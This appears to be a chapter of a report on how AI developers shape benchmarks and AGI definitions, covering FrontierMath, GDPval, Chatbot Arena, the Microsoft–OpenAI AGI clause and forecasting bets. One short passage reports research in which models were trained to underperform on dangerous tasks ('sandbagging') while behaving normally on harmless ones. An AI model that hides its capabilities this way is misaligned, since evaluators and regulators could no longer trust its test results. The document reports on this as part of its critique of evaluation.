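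A test that the best models cannot yet pass is expensive to make. A research-level mathematics problem needs one specialist to write it and another to check it, whereas almost any adult can write a grade-school word problem. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI contributed technical expertise as well as money.

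Running a test can also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 unsolved mathematics problems cost about $20,000.

Developers also need scores when they launch a model, and until then only they can decide who may test it. Baack and colleagues examined 139 releases, of which 112 came with at least one benchmark result. Tests do not stay useful for long, because models saturate them. About 60% of the benchmarks in the sample dated from 2024 or 2025. A company that releases several models a year therefore constantly needs new tests, and often has the money and staff to make them.

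Developers also have an engineering reason to write tests. They want to know where their models fail at the jobs their customers do, and public tests may not cover those jobs. Once a team has built a test for its own use, publishing it takes little extra work.

### Writing the test: GDPval

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test closely modelled on its Charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It is named after gross domestic product and covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (EconoTimes' report on GPT-6 Astra, 2026).

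OpenAI chose occupations that have high total wages and are done mostly on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on work they had done, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and attached the required files. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work to be as good as the expert's or better.

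The test fits some parts of the definition better than others. Choosing occupations by output and wages gives "economically valuable" a clear meaning. The blind comparison is a fair test of "outperform humans", except that the headline score counts ties as well as wins, and matching a human is not outperforming one. It is more doubtful that the test covers "most" such work, since a list of computer jobs leaves out plumbing, cooking and the physical side of nursing. The test is weakest on "highly autonomous", because the model receives a clear request with the necessary files and hands in one piece of work.

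In a real firm, finding out what the task is and who has the information can be most of the work. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who must determine colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict or be confidential. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks the paper surveyed, only 118, or 23%, were described as including any organisational difficulty of this kind. Two of its four authors work at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI developers, so they have an interest in the demand for new tests.

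The first published GDPval scores suggest that OpenAI's authorship did not tilt the results. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which equalled or beat the experts in just under half of the comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about 39%. If OpenAI had rigged the tasks, its own model would presumably have come first. But writing the test let OpenAI choose its subject. Someone who thinks AGI means learning efficiently, or matching an educated adult, would have built a different test, and GDPval makes the economic definition easier to use.

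### Paying for the test: FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems come from most branches of modern mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A computer can mark this answer without anyone reading a proof.

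OpenAI commissioned 300 of these problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the problems and most of the answers, which its competitors had never seen.

Under the contract, Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to mention the company's role publicly. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%.

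A post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong brought the arrangement to wide attention in January 2025. According to the post, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material. The agreement was verbal, and one reader urged Epoch to get it in writing.

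Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset and said that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score itself. The economist Romer quoted this admission in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

Epoch apologised for its lack of openness. It acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that many of them had not known. It promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access from the start. It also said it was finalising a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. That set was not yet ready when OpenAI announced its score.

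The secrecy wronged the contributors whether or not it affected o3's result. Access could have affected the result most obviously through training on the problems, which people at OpenAI denied doing. A company could also train on similar problems of its own, or compare several versions of a model on the known questions and release the one that did best. A promise not to train would not clearly rule out either.

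The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. This is weaker evidence of foul play than it looks, because in December OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, as it had for the ARC puzzles, and the set of problems had also changed.

The held-out problems give better evidence. By 2026 FrontierMath had a base set, called Tiers 1 to 3, and a harder addition, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions the company had and on those whose solutions it lacked:

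| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In the base set, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI could study, but in Tier 4 it did much worse on them. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, also did worse on those problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were in the held-out part, although that part was smaller.

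These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the base set has only 53 held-out problems and chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten points. By the usual calculation, the figures are compatible with scores on the problems OpenAI could study being anywhere from slightly lower to nearly 25 points higher than on the held-out ones. Reducing the margin of error to five points either way would take about 770 problems of each kind, and FrontierMath has 338 in total.

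In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These errors were a larger fault than OpenAI's influence and had no obvious connection to who paid for the benchmark.

By September 2026 the hardest tier was no longer hard for the leading systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 unpublished problems. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI declared the tier saturated and quoted Epoch's Greg Burnham on the "end of one era, start of another."

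The same announcement may contain the best evidence that FrontierMath was sound. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's problems, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 out of 41), while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the same year, scored 83.0%. Access may have helped OpenAI a little, but it cannot explain why models in general came to solve these problems.

Epoch released its newest test, FrontierMath Erdős, that month. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no sponsor could have bought the solutions. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, on a budget of $300 a problem, and four other models solved none.

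### Trying many models in private: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a university project, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their games. It also lets developers enter unreleased models under code names.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these contests and concluded that private trials had distorted the ranking. A developer could test many versions privately and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

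Luck alone makes it worthwhile to enter many variants of a model. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and chance typically moves a rating by eight points in either direction. The highest rating will on average be about 16 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model, whose ratings differed by 17 points.

The paper also found that a few companies received most of the votes and requests. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models whose weights anyone could download had received less than 30% combined. Developers can learn from this data what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, training on it more than doubled a model's win rate on a similar test.

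LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors, that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to run more tests did not mean others were treated unfairly. The reply is fairly persuasive about luck, since a released model keeps collecting votes and a lucky start should fade. It is less persuasive about data, because a company that has run dozens of trials gains a lasting advantage from what it learns about voters' tastes. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, so the critics also had an interest in the ranking.

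Meta did more than run repeated trials. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers of the launch figures would have assumed that one model produced them all.

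### Choosing which results to show

Even when every score is accurate, a developer can choose which ones to publish. Baack and colleagues found that 146 of the 231 benchmarks in their study appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 in the announcement of only one model. The most popular test, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Two companies can therefore both publish impressive results while having few benchmarks in common.

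Developers also disagree about what a test measures. Its makers present LiveCodeBench as a test of programming, but developers described it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they listed its scores under "reasoning", and xAI once listed them under "cost-efficient intelligence". Known faults did little to discourage developers from using a test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of that test came after the estimate.

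Baack and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks in the announcements dealt with social bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers usually report those results in separate technical documents, which the study did not cover and which fewer people read.

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include unfavourable results but are also selective. Of the 40 rows, 27 include a score for at least one model from Anthropic or Google. Astra leads in 21 of these, ties in one and trails in five. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 57.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also trailed on an outside index that combines many tests. The other 13 rows include no competitor, and several of them report internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Each figure is the best that a model achieved at any effort setting, and the 99.9% that OpenAI reported on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its choice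 of harness.

GDPval is missing from the tables. EconoTimes pointed out that the published results therefore do not show how Astra performs across the range of paid work that OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to. Readers cannot tell whether the company had come to consider the test too easy or out of date, or whether the result was disappointing.

A developer can deserve credit for dropping a test. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark that it had helped to prepare, and published evidence that leading models had been exposed to its contents. Readers could therefore check OpenAI's reason, which they cannot do when a developer leaves a benchmark out of its results table without explanation.

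### Influence without cheating

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that the deeper harm occurs even when nobody cheats. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described forms of oppression that arise from ordinary, well-meant behaviour. Researchers with modest budgets spend their time raising scores on tests that large companies have made important, and the companies use the resulting progress to gain prestige and sales. Groups that cannot afford the computing power, or that work on less widely spoken languages, get little recognition. Users have to trust scores that they cannot examine. Because the best-known tests come from a few Western institutions, people treat their makers' view of what matters as a neutral standard.

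The paper calls this an "avoidable" injustice, a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. No single company created the system, but the powerful ones could change it and have not. The paper proposes that regulators set up regular tests for particular uses and places, and let the people affected dispute what counts as success.

The held-out problems and Anthropic's scores suggest that FrontierMath kept working reasonably well as a test, so the paper goes too far when it says that behaviour like OpenAI's and Epoch's "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Its argument about direction is stronger. Even a perfectly accurate test can lead thousands of people to work on whatever its sponsor values. This matters especially for AGI, because the dispute over its definition is largely about which abilities are worth having.

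A wider review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reached similar conclusions about incentives. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre read about 110 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024. Several described benchmarks as marketing material. One found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, which means that tests requiring huge amounts of data and computing suit companies better than universities. Another found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks supplied the code needed to repeat their results. A third found that nine of 30 models came with a report on whether their training data overlapped with the tests.

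Developers can also have a commercial interest in lower scores. The review covers "sandbagging", where a developer makes a model look weaker than it is, for instance to avoid regulation. Researchers have trained models to fail on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed studies whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, and found them by following citations from the "Everything in the Whole Wide World" paper and its successors. Their review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it cannot show how often these problems occur, because it was unlikely to include studies that found a benchmark sound.

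### Independent makers need developers too

Even outsiders who make tests depend on developers for much of what they need. Epoch could test GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra before their release only because OpenAI let it. A company could refuse early access to a tester whose results it disliked. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a Google project that had already translated them into a form a computer can check.

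Test makers also have financial ties to the AI industry. OpenAI commissioned harder problems from Epoch in addition to the original 300, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, gave money to the FrontierMath pilot. Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Testers can also get good publicity from a launch announcement. OpenAI's page for Astra includes praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as well as Burnham's remark.

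None of this shows that these testers biased their results, and at least one choice suggests that Epoch AI did not. After the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, at a total cost of over $220,000. These raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Epoch published the extra results separately and kept the official score at 3%, when it could have given its former sponsor a score nearer 7%. It did not report giving the other companies' models the same extra attempts, though, so despite this careful reporting, Astra had more chances to produce impressive results.

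### Telling bias from involvement

AI developers can write good tests. OpenAI wrote GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues judged generally valid for its purpose. Developers have also published tests on which their own models did badly, as OpenAI did with GDPval. This counts somewhat in their favour, but a low first score does a company little harm if it expects to announce progress with its next model. Publishing a test on which a competitor's model beats its own is stronger evidence in a developer's favour.

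It is reasonable to start out suspicious of a developer's test, but some kinds of evidence could confirm or remove that suspicion. The most direct is a comparison of how the developer's model scores on problems the developer could see and on problems it could not. Because the hidden problems may be harder, the tester also has to make this comparison for a competitor that has seen neither group. Suppose the developer's model solves 60% of the visible problems and 50% of the hidden ones, while the competitor's model solves 55% and 48%. The hidden problems are then about seven points harder for a model with no special access, so only the remaining three points of the developer's gap could be due to access. The comparison works only if the tester chooses the hidden problems at random and keeps enough of them to detect a small difference.

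If a benchmark keeps none of its problems hidden, an analyst could compare how a developer's models rank on the developer's own tests and on other people's tests of the same ability. If the models regularly rank higher on the developer's own tests, its authorship is probably affecting the results. The analyst could start with the 36 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues identified. One case would prove little, because a company that cares about programming may both write programming tests and build models that are good at programming.

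Each published score may be correct, so checking the scores may not reveal private trials or selective tables. Outsiders also need to know how many variants a company tried and which tests it ran. A developer could list its tests before it has the results and then publish every result, as medical researchers register a trial before they begin. Such a list would have made Meta's 27 variants public from the start, and it would show readers of Astra's launch tables whether OpenAI had run GDPval.

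## 2018 to 2026: contracts, forecasts and bets that fixed a criterion in advance

Developers seldom say which tests they will report before they see the results. People who sign contracts, run forecasting sites or make bets about AGI are under more pressure to set a criterion in advance. If a licence or payment depends on whether AGI exists, somebody may have to rule on it, and whoever stands to lose will look for loopholes in the wording. Public forecasts also need stated conditions so that people can tell whether the forecasters were right.

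### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this condition through the companies' later announcements. The contract stayed secret until a trial in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract copied its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

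That wording suits a mission statement better than a contract because it doesn't specify how to measure "most" economically valuable work. A system that outperformed people in jobs that pay 55% of all wages but employ only 40% of workers would meet the definition if one counts wages, but not if one counts workers.

The companies dealt with the vagueness by letting OpenAI's nonprofit board determine when the company had attained AGI (Fortune, 2024). A declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to court files that GeekWire examined. Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted the clause. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some of them thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind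 in AI to refuse.

In 2023 the companies added a financial test. Futurism describes a second threshold, "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare once its models were capable of generating the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, roughly $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) found the same figure in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gives about $100 billion and treats the profits as a condition added to the Charter's definition. That would make AGI harder to declare, whereas the separate threshold Futurism describes would make it easier. It is unclear how anyone would show that a model was "capable of" such profits before it had earned them. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

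An Ars Technica article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *What is AGI?* (2025), objected that using this test confuses commercial success with cognitive ability. It is a poor definition of AGI, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion and a general one would earn nothing if its maker gave it away. But the clause makes sense as a settlement between investors, since it would let OpenAI withhold its technology only once Microsoft could expect an adequate return on its investment. It is probably weak evidence of what either company thought intelligence was.

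By 2025 OpenAI's and Microsoft's views of AGI matched their interests. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that outdid an advanced programmer, though programming is a small part of economically valuable work. Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its consent to become a conventional for-profit company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI making that change by the end of the year.

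Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the panel's finding, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. A finding of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

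A panel is a reasonable remedy for a conflict of interest, but it does not clarify a vague definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had not published criteria or said who would sit on the panel. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process OpenAI had agreed to were unchanged.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger. The agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The immediate cause was commercial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI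 wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can use any cloud provider, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales or has to fear a declaration of AGI.

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | Test | Who would have gained from a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | the Charter's definition | OpenAI, by keeping later models from Microsoft |
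| 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | the Charter's definition and, reportedly, $92 billion to $100 billion in potential profits | OpenAI, by keeping later models from Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if a panel agreed | no published criteria | OpenAI, by ending revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | nobody, for the purposes of the contract | none | neither company |

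OpenAI never invoked the clause. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived, but by then the remark could no longer cause Microsoft any loss.

### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, tried to get a court to make the declaration instead. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, he alleged that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and so lay outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology (Musk, *Complaint*, 2024). He asked the court to determine whether GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside the licence (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract*, 2024).

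Much of his evidence was exam results that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, including 77% on a test for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted the "Sparks" paper by Microsoft's own researchers. From the exam scores he concluded that GPT-4 was better than people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". But the Charter requires a highly autonomous system that is better than people at most economically valuable work, and passing a sommelier's exam doesn't show that a system can run a restaurant's wine cellar. The sentence he quoted from "Sparks" also called GPT-4 "incomplete". The Decoder added that GPT-4 had done poorly at reasoning on another benchmark, GAIA.

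Musk's argument about incentives was better. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and most of its members had left when he returned days later. Musk alleged that the new board was beholden to Microsoft and would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. He compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away. A year later Microsoft feared the opposite, that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Both fears were reasonable at the time, because a board with a stake in the finding may lean either way, depending on which business partner it most needs to please.

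OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk took the dispute to a federal court a few months later, and it came to trial in spring 2026. By then the central question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case", and that AGI was in the background throughout the trial but hardly ever discussed directly.

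On 18 May the jury took only two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so it never had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). PBS reported that Musk said on social media he would appeal.

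### The Metaculus question

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, took a more exact approach. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened that January. A "weakly general" system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily, as listed in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*:

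| Criterion | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, by convincing judges that the human is the machine | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, but in five-minute chats with amateurs |
| Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge on which people also score 90% | A system scored 90.1% on the original sentences in November 2019 |
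| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages alone | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in 2023, though OpenAI gave it images only for questions that needed them |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image, with under 100 hours of play | The main obstacle for some forecasters, along with the rule that one system must do everything |

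A system had therefore arguably met the second criterion two months before the question opened. Metaculus cannot drop that criterion without changing the question, even though the challenge's organisers no longer regard the challenge as a test of common sense. The SAT criterion is little more useful now that models solve research-level mathematics problems.

Even so, the question was still open in September 2025. The median date forecast on Metaculus had moved later while the models improved. The median was 18 October 2025 when somebody created a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* It was 14 October 2026 by about December 2024, and 16 April 2027 by about September 2025, when forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date after May 2030.

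The delay may have less to do with intelligence than with finding someone to run the tests. One system has to meet all four criteria, and somebody has to test it and announce the result. AI developers have little commercial reason to enter their best models in an old-fashioned chatbot contest or have them play a game from the 1980s. OpenAI has also withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that did best at the Turing test. A trader in the related market bet against weak AGI because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion and the requirement that a single system meet all four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest criterion, because it is the only one in which human opponents try to make the machine fail.

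The related market lacked such exact criteria. It was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one person declined to bet, saying that "industry experts" are biased. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* did better because its author chose the tasks, wanted them done and ran the tests, so nobody else had to agree about what AGI meant. The author listed everyday tasks and promised to resolve the question once a single AI could do more than five of them. It resolved in November 2025.

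### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They expect ordinary adults to manage the first four and experts the next two, while the last four would stretch the most capable people alive:

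1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in The New York Times, with nothing made up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
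5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also largely unaided.
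10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. Using ten entirely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. Both men must approve the judges, who will assess whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has tried it, which avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

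Marcus pledged to donate $2,000 and Brundage $20,000 whatever the result, with the loser's donation going to a charity of the winner's choice. The result therefore affects only who picks the charity and, more importantly, the two men's reputations. If only the loser had to donate, Brundage would need a 20,000/22,000, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. Forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, although they thought it 99% likely that AI would manage the novels by 2030 and 90% likely that it would manage the proofs.

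*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet has a year left, and the public evidence as of late 2026 is uneven.

It is strongest for mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to put it into a form that a computer can check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) rightly warns against crediting Astra with what a different system discovered. The tenth task requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one proof does not complete it. The discovery is a candidate for the ninth task, but the judges would have to decide whether solving an old problem shifts a paradigm, and how much help the model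 had.

Astra has also done very well on ARC Prize's newest set of unfamiliar games, which is relevant to the fourth task, although "almost any new video game" covers far more than those puzzles. Models have long been able to write obituaries, legal briefs and computer programs. Never inventing a fact or leaving a bug is harder, and a few good examples cannot establish that a model meets that standard. Even 20 faultless briefs would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. The film and novel tasks raise a similar problem, since a judge has to decide how many mistakes to allow. The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks have no score and depend entirely on taste.

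Eight tasks is also a high threshold for a test of general intelligence. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six, and Brundage would lose the bet. To win, he needs a system to complete at least two of the last four as well, which hardly any person could do. One reader commented under the bet that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, so the bet is an indicator. A losing score of six or seven would be only weak evidence that AGI in the educated-adult sense has not arrived.

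### What the commitments were worth

The parties to a commitment can agree to change or drop it, and Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote theirs three times. They did so because a declaration of AGI would have hurt one of them regardless of what the machine could do. No model had prompted the changes by passing the old test, so this was not the usual kind of goalpost-moving. Both companies had a reason to bargain over the term "AGI", and they eventually found it easier to run the partnership without it.

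Metaculus avoided that trouble because nobody's licence depends on the answer. But its forecasters still have to use criteria from 2020, and at least two of those have lost most of their value as evidence. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks that are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but those tasks need judges to interpret phrases such as "Nobel-caliber". Criteria that anyone can check without an expert, such as an SAT percentile, seem easier to meet without general intelligence.

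Marcus and Brundage have changed the wording of their bet too. They added the comparison with The New York Times, and they made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. They made these changes openly and by agreement, before they knew who was winning, which is much easier to defend than reinterpreting a task after a machine has done it.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman had named a definition or a test. Marcus replied by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. He chose them as a sceptic, so they may well favour his side. But he published them 20 months before Astra's release, and Brundage, who expected machines to succeed, accepted them as a fair test.

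## 2025 and 2026: definitions that combine many tests into one score

Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do any eight of the ten tasks. Anyone who combines many tests into one composite score must also decide how far success on one test can make up for failure on another. The best-known composite score for AGI appeared in October 2025, and Marcus is one of its authors.

### Ten domains of ability

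Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, so they needed a list of what such an adult can do. They adapted one from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests for people. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Its hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom.

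The definition has ten domains, each worth 10%. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as an AGI. The points in this table are out of ten:

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
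| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
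| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but neither model got any points for storing new memories. Neither got any of the four points for avoiding invented facts, such as a strategy for a South African campaign that Napoleon never fought.

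The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time and grade the answers themselves. This lets them replace a saturated or contaminated benchmark without changing what counts as AGI, which avoids a common cause of complaints about moving goalposts. However, two graders may give the same system different scores.

The pass mark also seems too high for the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% means mastering every domain, which is more than a college degree requires. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, though nobody would doubt their general intelligence.

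In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the much stronger models released since had no official score.

### How to average

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would average 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

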